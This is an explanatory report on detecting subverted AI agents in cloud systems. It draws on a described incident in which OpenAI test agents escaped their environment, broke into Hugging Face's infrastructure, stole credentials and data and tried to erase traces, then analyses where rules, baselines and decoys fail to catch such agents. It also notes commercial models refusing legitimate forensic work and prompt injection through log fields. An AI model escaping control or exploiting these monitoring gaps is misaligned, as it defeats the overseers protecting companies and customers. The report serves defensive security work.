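Companies with many containers usually run them with Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns each container to a machine, starts the container and replaces it if it fails. Each machine is called a node, a group of nodes is called a cluster, and containers run in small units called pods. People and programs manage a cluster by sending requests to its control server, for example to create a pod or to read a "secret", which is a stored password or key. The Kubernetes audit log records these requests, including refused ones. CloudTrail records when somebody creates a cluster on AWS, but not when somebody creates a pod inside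 it. Customers of AWS's managed Kubernetes service have to turn the audit log on.

A network flow record gives the two addresses in a connection, the time, the number of bytes and whether the network allowed it. It doesn't contain what the two sides sent. Many websites can share one address, so an analyst may also need the record of name lookups, in which a machine asks for the address of a site by name.

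| Record | Identity it carries | How an analyst ties it to a cloud credential |
|---|---|---|
| Host process and file records | An operating-system user and a process number | The machine's ID, which AWS uses as the session name, and the time of the request |
| Kubernetes audit log | A Kubernetes user or service account | The cloud role that the company has linked to that account, or the node's own role |
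| Network flow records | An address | The machine or pod that held the address at that moment, and then its role |
| Name lookups | The address of the machine that asked | The same way as for flow records |

Kubernetes service accounts are separate from the cloud provider's identities, which may also be called service accounts. If a company has linked a pod's service account to an AWS role, CloudTrail's record of the pod assuming the role names that service account. If it hasn't, the pod may be able to use its node's role, and CloudTrail then shows only the node. A caller can also sign in to Kubernetes with AWS credentials, and the Kubernetes log entry can then include the AWS role.

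Suppose CloudTrail shows the storage agent's role reading a customer export at 02:10. The analyst uses the session name to find the machine, where the host record shows that a script the agent had written a minute earlier made the request. A flow record shows 40 megabytes leaving for an outside address at 02:12, and the DNS lookup record gives the name of a file-sharing site. Together, these records nearly establish what happened to the file after the agent read it, which CloudTrail could not show. They would add much less if the agent deleted a backup, because the host record would show the agent's usual program connecting to the usual storage service, as it does every night.

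### What each record could show of the intrusion

The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. One of the company's workers (programs that process uploaded datasets) opened it and returned its own local files, including credentials. OpenAI found that the agents ran no commands at this stage, so a record of programs starting would have shown nothing unusual, but a record of opened files might have shown the worker reading its own settings.

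A second flaw let the agents run commands on the workers, which a host sensor is more likely to catch. The agents then took the cloud credentials of the underlying machines. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent used such credentials to sign in to Kubernetes as the node itself. Kubernetes allowed it to see that node and its pod but refused its wider requests, including those for secrets. The Kubernetes audit log would show these refusals under a valid identity.

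On the evening of 11 July, the agents created a pod with access to its host's entire file system. From there they took control of the node and spread to eleven nodes, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the permission to create pods belonged to a storage component, which could create them anywhere in the cluster, so Kubernetes accepted the request as authorised. A defender could have recognised the attack only by knowing that this component had no reason to create such a pod.

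One secret that the agents read contained 136 keys, including a credential that Hugging Face had shared between clusters and given administrator rights by mistake. According to noze, the credential gave access to several clusters, while OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another. A log entry made with that credential would name the shared connector, so the caller would be uncertain, as it is when several agents share a service account.

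Another key let machines join Hugging Face's private network. The agents used it to add 181 machines, according to Tailscale, which makes the network software. Hugging Face had created the key for automated testing, which routinely adds short-lived machines, so one more would have looked normal. The total number added, or machines joining from an unfamiliar place, would have been better evidence of misuse.

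The cloud audit log was also of some use. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which tests whether an action would work without carrying it out. According to Hatagale, AWS's permission system refused all the real changes they requested. Such tests and refusals are strange for a program that converts datasets, but engineers and infrastructure agents routinely make dry runs as a precaution.

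### Why the signals did not bring anyone in sooner

Hugging Face's two accounts of how it detected the intrusion seem to conflict. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face credits a language model that reviews the company's security alerts to separate real signals from daily noise, and writes that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise." Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. According to noze's summary of the timeline, several layers of the company's defences produced signals, but their severity was not raised as it should have been.

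Both accounts can be true if the model combined the signals into one alert that ranked too low to page anybody. Hatagale and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* read the timeline this way. noze takes it to mean that correlation itself was missing, so nobody had the whole picture during the attack. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as writing that its defenders "had to correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agents kept trying new routes. This gives noze's reading some support, but it describes the defenders' own work, and an automatic alert could have existed before they began.

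The first reading is more likely because it agrees with the disclosure and fits Hugging Face's chosen fix, which was faster paging. Faster paging would help little if the company's software had never connected the signals. If this reading is right, Hugging Face already had enough records to detect the intrusion but lacked a rule for waking someone up.

The delay was at most about 57 and a half hours, mostly over a weekend. The agents first extracted secrets at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

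According to SANS, a security training organisation, the early signals ranked so low because each probe alone fell below the threshold for escalation. The writer of the SANS explanation helped produce the Cloud Security Alliance's review of the incident, which members of Hugging Face's team checked. Correlation is supposed to solve this problem, but the combined alert needs its own severity rating, because twenty minor signals will still produce a minor alert if it keeps the rating of its parts.

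### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay published with the timeline, counts 17,613 actions by the agents. Investigators grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The daily totals and descriptions come from noze.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment; setting up communications |
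| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Kubernetes and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials; reaching internal systems and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out; trying to keep access; cleaning up |

These figures come from the agents' logs, not from Hugging Face's sensors. Investigators rebuilt the actions "from the agent's logs on a code sandbox", according to the timeline quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The sandbox was an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half of the five days, and its sensors could not have recorded what they did elsewhere. Much of the detail comes from logs that the intruders happened to leave behind, and a company with equally good telemetry might recover far less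 without such logs.

Most of the actions failed, and by Hatagale's count only 56 of them, about 0.3%, took data out. Reading the rest by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used language models to analyze the log. The models reconstructed the sequence of events and listed the stolen credentials in hours, rather than the days the company would have expected. The deeper analysis mattered because, according to noze, a plain text search had found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets.

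Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

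The agents also left misleading evidence by scattering code from their hacking test across the machines they reached. Responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. A file record can show that a suspicious program is on a host without showing whether it is dangerous, so rebuilding was safer than deciding case by case.

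### Setting a limit on the damage

Flow records were most useful after the attack, for working out what the agents could not have taken. The agents had read an internal database of the dataset service, but according to noze, Hugging Face's flow records rule out bulk extraction.

Byte counts alone can limit how much data the agents could have taken. Suppose a database holds 500 gigabytes, and flow records show that it sent two gigabytes to the compromised workers during the intrusion. The agents then obtained at most two gigabytes by that route, less whatever the workers fetched for their normal jobs. The records can't show which customers' data was in those two gigabytes, but the company can rule out that the agents copied the whole database this way, even without knowing what they were looking for.

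This limit applies to the database, not the whole intrusion. OpenAI found that agents downloaded four private code repositories and, from a user's account, a private file of 731 megabytes. They downloaded the file with a forged token that Hugging Face's systems accepted. In a flow record, that transfer could look like any customer downloading a large file, so an investigator would need the platform's access records to find it.

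Name lookups can also carry small amounts of data out of a network. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of the public evidence by Swarm traces, reports that the agents used lookups this way. A company that wants to put an upper limit on how much data it lost should therefore check its lookup records as well as its large transfers.

### What is strange for a worker and normal for an agent

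Elastic published a list that matches the stages of the intrusion to detection rules its customers can turn on. It wrote the list after the event, from public reports, and disclaims complete coverage. It also demonstrated one of its products on a replay that used mock data. The list is good evidence of which records a defender would need. It gives little reason to think the rules would have stopped any part of the intrusion, especially as Hugging Face already had signals from several layers.

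Elastic names 17 rules for Kubernetes activity and five for AWS for the stage in which the agents used stolen credentials. The proportion partly reflects which rules Elastic happened to have, but a company with only CloudTrail would lack the records needed to run the 17 Kubernetes rules.

The next table compares two kinds of software on some of the main signals from Elastic's list. One is a worker that only converts datasets, like those at Hugging Face. The other is an infrastructure agent, like the storage agent but with permission to manage containers too. The ratings are judgements about typical jobs.

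| Signal | Record | Dataset worker | Infrastructure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a command shell or a download tool | Host | Abnormal | Routine |
| Searches settings and files for passwords or keys | Host | Abnormal | Rare, apart from loading its own credentials |
| Lists secrets across a whole cluster | Kubernetes | Abnormal | Rare, unless it manages passwords |
| Creates a pod with access to the host's files | Kubernetes | Abnormal | Rare; some storage and monitoring tools need one |
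| Asks AWS which identity it is using | CloudTrail | Unusual | Routine |
| Contacts a site for the first time | Network | Usually abnormal | Routine, for example to read documentation |

All six signals are at least unusual for the worker, and a defender could write the rules without knowing anything about AI. But three of them are routine for the agent. Elastic recommends filtering out noisy events by the program that started them and the machine's role, while keeping its most important alarms on even for approved agents. Those alarms cover unexpected shells and downloads, collecting credentials and using them, and connections to unusual destinations.

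That advice is right about credentials. An agent that is cleaning up storage has no good reason to search the host for other programs' keys, even if it was approved to run. The advice is less convincing about shells and new destinations. Many agents work by running shell commands, so an alarm on each shell would mostly go off during normal work.

Other signs help show that an AI agent was at work. Hugging Face's responders noticed that the intruders repeated actions that had already succeeded, and followed skilled steps with malformed commands. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also lists repetition, along with many actions running in parallel. Like the habits Clark saw in the Marimo case, these signs don't help on a machine that runs the company's own agent.

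A more promising sign that Elastic reports is that the intruders' searches contained terms from the test they were trying to pass, which revealed their goal. Host records can include the full text of a command, so they sometimes contain evidence of purpose that the provider's record of a file read lacks. If the storage agent searched for "customer list" when it was supposed to be deleting expired backups, an analyst would have reason to ask why. But a subverted agent doesn't need to write anything so revealing, and many harmful commands look routine.

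### The cost of keeping these records

A cloud audit log covers a whole account, but host records exist only where the company has installed a sensor. On some services the provider manages the host, and customers can't install one. Whoever controls a machine can also tamper with its sensor, a weakness the provider's audit log doesn't have. The agents gained full control of at least one Hugging Face node, and Swarm traces reports that they tried to remove traces of their work. The sensor should therefore send its records off the machine as soon as it writes them, and investigators should put less trust in records written after a takeover.

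A Kubernetes pod may exist for only a few minutes, and its files and local logs normally disappear with it. Another pod may soon take over its IP address, so a network flow record is of little use later unless the company also recorded which pod held that address at the time. Rebuilding machines after an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, also destroys any evidence that nobody has copied.

Recording every program start also produces a lot of data. A company with 100 hosts, each starting ten programs a second, would collect about 86 million records a day. At one kilobyte per record, that is 86 gigabytes a day, before counting opened files, connections or lookups. Agents, including the company's own, increase the volume because they run many small commands and retry the ones that fail. Hugging Face lists "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that AI intruders increase.

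A company that can't afford everything could start with Kubernetes audit logs and flow records, which need no software on each host. Sensors are most worth paying for on machines that open files from strangers, since that is how the agents entered Hugging Face, and on those that run the company's own agents.

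## Can alarms separate a subverted agent from ordinary automation?

Nobody can read millions of log entries a day, so companies use software to pick out the few that deserve attention. The three main methods are fixed rules, baselines and decoys. A fixed rule raises an alarm when a record matches a pattern written in advance. A baseline is a statistical picture of an identity's normal activity, and new activity that departs too far from it raises an alarm. A decoy is a fake credential or resource with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alarm.

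### Fixed rules

Clark recommends alarms for an intruder's goals, such as gaining administrator rights. These alarms are fixed rules, so they work from the agent's first day without a training period, and staff can easily see why one went off.

Rules that describe known attacks are harder to get right. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several methods in a simulated cloud modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulation had 200 employees, 23 services and about 415,000 log events a day. It included 26 types of attack and some harmless activity that resembled them. A set of 29 known-bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Canale then tuned a fuller set of rules as a security team would, switching off each rule for the identities that had triggered it during harmless work. The tuned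 rules found 60% of the attacks with 62 false alarms a day.

The tuned rules missed most new types of attack. Canale wrote 16 attack types before settling the rules and ten afterwards. The rules found 85% of the earlier attacks but only 22% of the later ones. Adding baselines helped little with the later attacks. A method that combined them with the tuned rules found 97% of the earlier attacks and 30% of the later ones. A subverted agent is probably closer to the later group, since few security teams have seen one.

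Tuning could also keep alarms from catching the agent itself. If the storage agent's ordinary deletions kept triggering a mass-deletion rule, staff would probably exempt its role, and the exemption would cover harmful deletions too.

Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from public information, considered anomaly detection the most practical way to find threats nobody has seen before. But the interviews also suggested that signatures written by people have historically worked better than automatic flags for unusual activity, and one expert warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in. These are opinions, but Canale's results support the worry about new threats.

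### How a baseline works

Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, describe a simple baseline for CloudTrail records. Applied to the storage agent, it would work like this:

1. Choose the identity. The software tries to trace each request back to the account that first assumed the role. If several programs share the identity, the baseline mixes their habits together.
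2. Count its actions over a training period. Nandan and colleagues used about 57 days of records, and counted how often each account used each resource, service, type of request and software name.
3. Score new activity. Each request earns points for features that were rare in training, for errors, and for arriving in a burst.
4. Set a threshold. A score of 0.5 or more raises an alarm. A lower threshold would catch more attacks and raise more false alarms.

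The next table shows scores for two hypothetical requests, using the example weights from Nandan and colleagues. In the first, an uncompromised agent queries a monitoring service it seldom uses while investigating a bucket that has doubled in size. In the second, a hijacked agent collects customer exports from a bucket it cleans every night.

| Feature of the request | Points | Innocent investigation | Hijacked agent |
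|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used resource | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Rarely used service | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rare type of request | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Rare software name | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Access denied | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 50 requests in five minutes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The innocent request raises an alarm, but the harmful one does not. The software also discards the file name and keeps only the bucket name, so opening a customer export looks the same as opening an expired file if both are in the same bucket.

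Other baselines use the order of actions. Canale's sequence model flags an action if it isn't among the ten that most often followed the identity's previous two actions in training. This could catch an agent that suddenly starts changing permissions after reading files. But unusual sequences are common in harmless work, and the model raised 14,000 false alarms a day.

Commercial products use similar training periods. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud AI agent was modified* documents an alert in Cortex, a security monitoring product. The alert requires the AWS or Google Cloud audit log and has a 14-day activation period and a 30-day training period. The basic alert is rated "informational", and a variation for unusual modifications is rated "low". Both ratings make sense because developers often change their agents.

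The Cortex alert detects changes to an agent, not the agent's own actions. It could expose an outsider who rewrote the storage agent's settings, but it wouldn't go off if the agent read instructions planted in a file, because nobody would have modified the agent.

### Measured results

Three studies from 2026 give figures for alarms on cloud activity, but only Nandan and colleagues, at the security company CrowdStrike, used real cloud audit logs. They tested the scoring method above and a neural network that learns which accounts normally use which resources. In *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) generated 8,500 artificial CloudTrail records, 15% of them attacks, and scored them on eight features such as source address, time of day and request rate.

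| Study and method | Data | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nandan and colleagues, scoring | CloudTrail logs from five organisations | Unknown | 3,282 of 3,358 alerts |
| Nandan and colleagues, neural network | The same logs | Unknown | 942 of 1,066 alerts |
| Pandey and colleagues, anomaly scores | Artificial CloudTrail records | 91.0% | 6.7%, later 4.1% |
| Canale, tuned rules | Simulated cloud | 60% | 62 a day |
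| Canale, baselines | Simulated cloud | 56% | 317 a day |
| Canale, tuned rules and baselines combined | Simulated cloud | 71% | 19 a day |

The five organisations' logs covered 60 days, and the tests used roughly the last three days. A cloud security expert reviewed every alert and judged that 98% of the scoring method's alerts and 88% of the neural network's were harmless. The network did better because it raised fewer alerts and ten of them were of at least medium risk, compared with one from the scoring method.

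Nobody reviewed the events that neither method had flagged, so the detection rate can't be calculated. The exact false-positive rate can't be calculated either, because the software grouped related events into one alert. But each alert contained at least one event, so the network wrongly flagged at least 942 of about 1.18 million distinct events, or 0.08%.

Somebody used a person's account to delete a storage bucket by hand, and the network failed to flag it. The account had already made several other requests to that bucket, so the network treated the deletion as routine. It could miss a deletion by a subverted storage agent for the same reason, since the agent makes requests to the same buckets every night.

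Pandey and colleagues report a complete set of figures, but they built both the normal activity and the attacks, and they describe the results as indicative only. Canale's simulation also favoured the defender, because it logged every layer and linked every identity to the others. When Canale ran the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where security testers had staged an intrusion, the baselines found 37% of the testers' activity but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, an experimental combination of methods produced one correct alert and the other methods found nothing. The records came from a single system, so the methods could not compare them with records from any other.

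None of these tests included a subverted AI agent. The high-risk alerts in the CrowdStrike study mostly seemed to involve people's accounts, and the other two studies simulated familiar kinds of intruders and rogue employees. The results show how well current alarms work on cloud activity, but a subverted agent is likely to be harder to detect.

### Why agents strain a baseline

Any alarm threshold is a compromise because an agent's innocent work varies so much. A tight threshold flags unusual but innocent investigations, while a loose one could let a hijacked agent do quite a lot before anybody noticed.

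Updates to the agent make this worse. A new model might check each file's history before deleting the file, which would suddenly double the number of requests. If the company changes the model or the prompt every two weeks, a 30-day training period always contains at least three versions of the agent. The company could restart the training after each change, but then the agent would run without a proper baseline much of the time.

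Pandey and colleagues' system was weakest in this early period. In their hardest scenario, an intruder imitated a real user's habits, and the system missed 45 of 280 attacks, all within the first seven days of the user's baseline. The researchers suggest applying stricter thresholds to new credentials until the system has recorded enough activity. That is reasonable for a new employee, but an agent that gets a new identity with every deployment would return to the strict period each time and raise more false alarms.

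A misaligned agent may also misbehave from its first day. If the storage agent has copied customers' names into its working notes every night since the company installed it, the copying is part of the baseline, and a night without it would be the anomaly. A hijacked agent may at least have been doing normal work during the training period.

Nandan and colleagues partly solved this by training their network to treat refused requests and unlikely software names as suspicious, however common they were in the training data. This keeps repeated refusals from being treated as normal, but it doesn't help with a harmful action that the agent has permission to take and that causes no error. The network also updates its memory as it runs, so it starts to treat repeated events as normal. This spares staff repeated alarms when an agent that hasn't been subverted changes its routine, but the network would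 also start to treat a subverted agent's new routine as normal.

More training data can't help when the actions are identical. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a test on office computers where an AI agent and an ordinary program ran the same script with the same pattern of connections, differing only in the remote service they contacted. A rule based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. The paper's detector could tell them apart because it recognised the address of the AI service, but that wouldn't distinguish a hijacked storage agent from a sound one, since both contact the same model. The paper argues that what matters is whether somebody authorised the tool, which can't be determined from behaviour alone.

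### Are repetitive agents easier to model?

Many agents have narrow jobs, so a defender could reasonably expect them to be more predictable than people. In the tests by Pandey and colleagues, travel caused about 38% of the false alarms and administrators working after hours caused about 21%. An agent that stays on one machine and runs on a schedule would not cause either kind of false alarm.

Deployment pipelines caused another 31%, but the system was comparing their request rates with those of individual users, so this may not count against the idea that software is easier. Scoring pipelines separately, along with two other fixes, cut the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 4.1%. This suggests that automation needs its own baseline, but it doesn't show how well one would work for an agent.

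Canale's results look worse for the defender. The best method for detecting attacks on people's accounts found 81% of them, while the best method for attacks on software identities found only 58%. Differences in both the attacks and the methods weaken this comparison. The first method raised about 14,000 false alarms a day, compared with 688 for the second.

A smaller experiment by Canale gives the best support for modelling repetitive software. Most of the methods had missed attacks that copied unusually large amounts of data. Canale added a baseline of how many rows each identity read from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar one for data copied between sites. Together they found 29 of 39 such attacks with no extra false alarms. A version that ignored the time of day raised alarms on nightly backups and missed most of the attacks that copied data between sites. Canale designed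 the new baselines after seeing which attacks the others had missed, so they might do less well on new ones, but they show that a large theft can stand out against a steady schedule.

None of this evidence involves an agent that chooses its own steps, but it does suggest that the company should give the storage agent's nightly clean-up and its open-ended investigations separate identities. The clean-up could then have a tight baseline, with an alarm that goes off if it suddenly reads ten times as much data as usual. Deleting the wrong backup still wouldn't trigger an alarm, because the number of deletions would be normal.

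### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false alerts if subverted sessions are rare. Suppose a large organisation's software runs a million sessions a day, and a subverted agent runs ten of them. Suppose also that an alarm detects 90% of subverted sessions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

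The alarm catches nine of the ten subverted sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. So staff receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are true. The general formula is:

```
share of alarms that are true = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

Here p is the share of sessions that are subverted, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. With the numbers above:

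```
(0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009
```

Under 1% of the alarms are true. If each false alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 167 hours a day, the full working day of about 21 people. Improving the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only one true alarm. To make half the alarms true, the organisation would have to cut the false-positive rate to about nine in a million, less than a hundredth of the original rate.

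This problem is well known in security, and Canale cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on it. The problem also explains why good test results can be misleading. Attacks made up 15% of the records in Pandey and colleagues' data. With a 91% detection rate and a 4.1% false-positive rate, about four in five alarms on that data would be true. At the same rates, about one alarm in 4,500 would be true in the organisation above.

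Security teams' experience does not necessarily contradict this. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a collection of cloud incidents for testing software that investigates alerts, contains 40.2% false alarms, which it describes as close to the share in real operations. That figure is the share of alerts that were false, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alert. The collection also covers security incidents of all kinds, which teams probably see far more often than subverted agents.

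The burden also depends on the company's size. At the same rates, a company with 1,000 sessions a day would get about one false alarm a day, which its staff could easily check, and a true alarm about every 111 days. After a hundred harmless alarms, staff might close the true alarm with a quick explanation, as OpenAI's staff did with the port sweep in June.

### Combining weak signals

Waiting until several signals point to the same identity can reduce false alarms. Canale's method gives each signal a weight between 0 and 1, and reduces the weight of signals from rules that go off often. In the version Canale recommends, a signal from a rule that goes off 90 times a day keeps a tenth of its original weight. The software then combines the weights into a risk score. Two different signals with a weight of 0.5 each give a score of 0.75, which passes the alarm threshold of 0.7, while weaker signals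 must be combined with more others to pass it. The score halves every six hours, so older signals count for less.

Canale found that this stronger discount for common signals, which needs no new records, cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day while still finding 62% of the attacks.

The combined method may work less well where agents are common. Canale's simulation included attacks that used a program no machine had run before. When new programs were rare, the method found 70% of these attacks. When the company was installing 300 harmless new programs a day, it found only 5%, because new programs were no longer unusual. Agents that write scripts all day could have the same effect. The alarm would stay quiet during their ordinary work, but it could also miss a hijacked agent's script among all the other new ones.

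### What decoys change

A decoy avoids much of this difficulty because the defender doesn't need to know what normal work looks like. The company might create a bucket called "payroll archive", fill it with invented files and configure no program to use it. Opening one of the files then raises an alarm, even if the request comes from the right machine with the right identity and detection by source address would miss it.

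Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 30% of subverted sessions touch a decoy and that one harmless session in a million does so by accident. The table compares the decoy with the alarm in the earlier example.

| Per million sessions, ten of them subverted | Earlier alarm | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% |
| True alarms | 9 | 3 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 75% |
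| Subverted sessions missed | 1 | 7 |

With the decoy, three of every four alarms are true, and staff could investigate all of them carefully. But seven subverted sessions trigger no alarm. A storage agent can delete the wrong backup, or copy customer exports from a bucket it uses every night, without touching a decoy.

The benefit also depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If 100 harmless sessions in a million touched a decoy, only 3 of 103 alarms would come from subverted agents. That could happen in a company with many agents that explore. Conventional software opens the files it was programmed to open, but a storage agent looking for duplicate files might open the payroll archive because it hasn't checked there yet.

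### The cloud-decoy study

In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that investigates what happens after something touches a decoy. They created one decoy storage bucket on AWS, named it to look like a company's finance archive and filled it with fake files. CloudTrail recorded every request to the bucket. Their software grouped related requests into sessions, and an AI agent then looked up further records and wrote a report for the security team.

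The researchers ran ten scripted scenarios. Some only listed the bucket's contents, while others opened files, deleted them or had their requests refused. The system reconstructed nine scenarios completely, with the right actions in the right order under the right identity. It only partly reconstructed the tenth, in which 20 minutes passed between listing the files and opening one. The system closed a session after 15 minutes without activity, so it treated the two steps as separate incidents. Reports took four to five minutes, and the researchers could trace every statement in them to the evidence.

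These are good results for investigation, but they provide little evidence about detection. Every scenario touched the decoy by design, so the study couldn't measure how many intruders would. It also included no harmless activity, so it couldn't measure a false-positive rate. The researchers scored the reports themselves. They acknowledge that a decoy can't catch an intruder who never touches it, and that in a real company, badly configured automation might touch one by mistake.

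The researchers also point out that if the investigator is an AI agent, an outsider could try to hijack it by planting instructions in log fields that the caller supplies, such as file names. They specify a defence that marks these fields as untrusted and separates them from the ones the provider fills in, but their prototype doesn't yet fully implement it.

Their argument about investigation workload is more useful for a company choosing between alarms. In their example, an account records a million events a day and a detector flags one in 10,000, which means about 100 investigations a day. That number grows with the account's activity, while the number of investigations from a decoy depends only on how often something touches it. A company that can't afford data event logging on all its buckets could also turn it on for the decoy alone. But adding many agents that explore would still increase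 the number of investigations.

### Would an AI agent touch a decoy?

For *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran ten leading models 951 times in an AWS test environment to see whether AI attackers would set decoys off. Attackers took an average of 14 minutes to get administrator rights. Tracebit reports that 95.9% of the agents that got that far had touched a decoy before their first critical action. The median warning was eight minutes, which would leave some time to respond even with CloudTrail's usual delay.

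The decoys still gave early warning when Tracebit told the models that decoys might be present, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos*, a round-up of security research. In that case, the share of runs that ended in full compromise fell from 20% to 3%.

This is strong evidence that decoys can catch an AI intruder that has to search for a way to gain more access. The 95.9% rate may not apply to subverted agents in general, because Tracebit's models were trying to attack the account, whereas the storage agent already has access to the files it might misuse. If the agent also wanted administrator rights, it would have to search in much the same way, and a decoy credential would be more likely to catch it.

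Tracebit reports no runs with harmless agents, so its benchmark gives no false-positive rate. For a company that wants to monitor its own agents, this is the most important missing figure. A useful test would run several ordinary agents on storage and maintenance work for a month in an account with decoys, and count how often they touched a decoy.

AI developers are interested in the method despite this gap. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) says that Anthropic uses decoys in its security programme and that Google DeepMind proposes them for detecting misaligned agents. OpenAI was adding decoys to its research environments after the July incident. Tracebit claims in *AI Agent Detection* that it already detects rogue agents in customers' systems, but gives no numbers or cases.

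A company can reduce false alarms by choosing which actions trigger them. The storage agent lists every bucket as part of its job, so an alarm on listing the decoy would go off every night. It would be better to ignore the listing and raise an alarm when the agent opens a file in the decoy, because exempting the agent altogether would make the decoy useless for watching it. An attempt to log in with a decoy credential is stronger evidence still, since an agent might read a stored password while taking an inventory but would have no obvious reason to use it.

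Tracebit describes an agent that touches a decoy as one that "needs investigation". That is about right, because a storage agent that opened a decoy payroll archive may only have been looking for duplicates.

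## Does joining cloud logs to the agent's own record settle the question?

The audit log shows what an agent did, and the agent trace can show what somebody asked it to do and what reason it gave for each step. An investigator can match the two entry by entry and look for logged requests that the task doesn't explain. This check could catch a storage agent that deletes the wrong backup, which alarms on cloud activity tend to miss.

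### Three requests from one session

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 Maria asks the storage agent to delete every backup more than 90 days old. The agent lists the backups, chooses a file and calls its deletion tool, whose code sends a request to AWS. AWS gives the request an ID and returns it to the tool. If data event logging is on, AWS also writes the ID in the CloudTrail record. If the tool's code then saves the ID in the trace, an investigator can match the two records exactly. The table shows three requests, with made-up IDs, that were made with the agent's role during that session.

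| Step in the join | August backup | Customer export | November backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task given | Delete backups over 90 days old | Same | Same |
| Tool call in the trace | Delete the backup of 14 August | None | Delete the backup of 30 November |
| Reason in the trace | Over 90 days old | None | Duplicate of a later backup |
| Request ID | 7F3A, in both records | B21C, in CloudTrail only | D940, in both records |
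| Action in CloudTrail | Deletion | Read | Deletion |
| Resource touched | The August backup | A file of customer data | The November backup |
| Did the task need it? | Yes | No | No |

The cloud logs and the agent's record agree about the August backup, so the investigator can conclude that the agent's own tool made the request and that Maria's task called for it. This clears that one deletion but not the agent, because a subverted agent may do most of its work properly.

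With the customer export, the investigator knows only that something used the role's credentials and that the trace doesn't account for it. A thief could have copied the credentials, or another program on the same machine could share the role. The agent could also have run a script, and the trace might show only the call that started it, not the requests that followed. Or the trace may have lost an entry. The source address and the host's process records can narrow this down, but the mismatch alone is weak evidence of subversion.

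The deletion of the November backup is the most useful of these findings. The agent's own tool removed a five-day-old file that the task excluded. The investigator can conclude that the agent exceeded its task, but doesn't yet know whether it was hijacked, misaligned or mistaken. The finding also depends on Maria's wording. If she had asked the agent to free up some space, deleting a duplicate might have been reasonable.

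A tool call can also lack an audit record. The request may have failed before it reached AWS, CloudTrail may not have delivered the record yet, or the company may not log data events for that bucket. The investigator should rule these out before suspecting that the trace describes something that never happened.

### Ways to link the records

If nobody saved the request IDs, investigators have to match cloud log entries to the agent's record by role, action, file and time. That works for a single deletion but works badly when several sessions share a role and open the same files within seconds of each other.

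OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for monitoring data. Its traces are made up of spans. Each span records one operation, and all the spans from one job share a trace ID. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for agents' operations, so that monitoring software can read traces from different products. It extends OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to a model. That document has the status "Development", and the project's registry lists many of the fields as moved to a separate repository, so a company that adopts them should expect changes.

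An example in the OpenTelemetry registry shows a model's message containing a tool call, with the tool's name and a call ID. AWS gives the resulting request a separate ID. The software that runs the tool handles both IDs, so it is the natural place to save them together.

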